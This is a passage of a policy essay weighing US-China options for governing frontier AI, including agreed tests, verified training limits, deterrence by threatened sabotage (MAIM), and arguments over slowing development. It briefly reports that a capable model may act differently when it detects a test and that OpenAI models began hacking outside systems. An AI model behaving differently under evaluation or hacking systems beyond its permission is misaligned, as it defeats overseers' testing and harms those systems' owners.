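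Both governments might accept neutral evaluators who reported only whether a company had complied. The Toda Peace Institute criticised Amodei's earlier idea of a coalition of democracies. It wanted a body with wider legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems, and verification methods that work when rivals don't trust each other. Nobody has yet shown that such methods would catch a secret research project.

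Agreeing on tests would be a more modest start. American and British government testers have already examined Kimi K3, whose weights are public, without needing China's cooperation. China can't do the same with closed American models, so Washington would have to offer something in return, such as results from a tester both sides accept. Tests also can't assess models that a developer hides, and a capable model may behave differently when it detects a test.

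### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a way to restrain rivals without trusting them, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and each country would hold back because it expected this.

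Sabotage could begin with spies or hackers quietly spoiling a training run, escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and end with missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought countries were already roughly in a position to sabotage each other this way, because AI projects are easy to disrupt. To keep the situation stable, they recommended making the steps of escalation clear, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them.

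MAIM works only if a government can detect a dangerous project in time and stop it without unacceptable losses. The government must also fear a rival's superintelligence more than the consequences of attacking the project, and the country it attacks must respond with restraint.

It is doubtful that a state could tell when a rival's AI progress had gone too far, because there is no obvious red line. Constantin notes that Anthropic recently announced it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research. That is close to the kind of development MAIM is supposed to prevent, yet no publicly known attack followed. Beijing may not have considered the threshold dangerous, or it may have preferred to copy the results.

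Escalation is a more serious problem. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a country to attack first, based on a guess about what a rival's software will soon be able to do. If the guess is wrong, the attacker has started a conflict over a threat that didn't exist. The victim also may not treat the attack as a measured warning, for example if a cyberattack on a power station cuts power to a hospital.

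American companies also train models at many sites and keep copies of their weights, and their researchers would still know the methods after a Chinese attack. China would have to destroy about 86 per cent of American compute to bring the two sides level. Spoiling one important training run would take far less, but the company could start again within weeks.

Supporters of deterrence by sabotage can reply that a threat doesn't have to be certain to deter, and that frightened governments will consider sabotage whether or not anybody approves. This is a fair description of the danger but a weak basis for a strategy, because good security undermines it. The better a country protects its data centres from spies, the less its rival can see and the more drastic an attack the rival would need. Secret sabotage could also make AI less safe if a developer didn't notice it and used the damaged model.

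### The case against slowing down

Mike Johnson objects to a moratorium because he says the United States would lose its edge. He is right about a long pause that China doesn't join. His objection is less convincing against pacing, which lets development continue, and Johnson himself has asked for independent auditors.

David Sacks, the Trump adviser, thinks the companies can handle the problem themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks credited the accord with getting them to accept responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start". Companies understand their systems better than any agency does, but self-policing depends on executives heeding safety warnings even when doing so is against their interests. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety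 warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed the accord but, as Parekh recounts, disagreed with the September call for a slowdown. In 2025 he had accused Amodei of thinking AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it, and argued that open development was safer. Nvidia sells more chips when development is fast, but that doesn't invalidate the concern about concentrated power.

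Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't want the company winning that competition to set the pace. Scientific American noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares days before its earlier call for a pause, which led sceptics to see the call as a business strategy. These are reasons to have a public agency decide on limits rather than to have no limits.

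Chinese experts who regard a slowdown as containment also have evidence for their view. Anthropic, which proposes pacing, described the democracies' present task in its scenarios for 2028 as "largely to avoid squandering our advantage". Amodei's plan would keep China short of chips while asking it to accept limits.

The kind of limit determines whether the leading country keeps its lead. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China. If both countries add the same wait to every generation, China stays about seven months behind for as long as the agreement lasts. If both stop at a fixed level of capability, China reaches it seven months after the United States and the lead disappears. The United States should therefore prefer limits on speed, and China should prefer a cap on capability. Amodei's waiting period is a limit on speed, while the limits that Altman and Brockman propose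 are closer to a cap.

The two governments might find it easier to agree on limits on a few AI abilities that frighten both of them, such as designing pathogens or spreading across computers without permission. The United States would give up little by letting China match it in abilities that neither country intends to use.

### The four risk questions

| Option | Frontier speed | Dangerous uses | Chance of war | Reversible? |
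|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pacing | Slows it at home, and abroad if rivals have less to copy | Little effect | Slightly lower | Yes |
| Incident hotline | No effect | Limits the harm after an accident | Lower | Yes |
| Shared safety research | May speed it up if models become more useful | Safer | Little effect | No, once published |
| Agreed tests | Slows it slightly | Fewer | Slightly lower | Yes |
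| Verified limits on training | Slows it most | Little effect on AI already in use | Lower if checks work; accusations of cheating could raise it | Yes, but both sides may rush afterwards |
| Threatened sabotage | Uncertain; may drive projects into hiding | May spoil models unnoticed | Much higher | Not after an attack |

A hotline and agreed tests do well on all four questions, but they would leave most of the danger from haste in place. Verified limits would address more of that danger, but they carry a risk when they end. If both countries kept buying chips during a two-year limit on training, both could run much larger projects afterward than before. A limit on training should therefore also cover the growth of chip stocks, or at least require several months' notice before either side withdraws.
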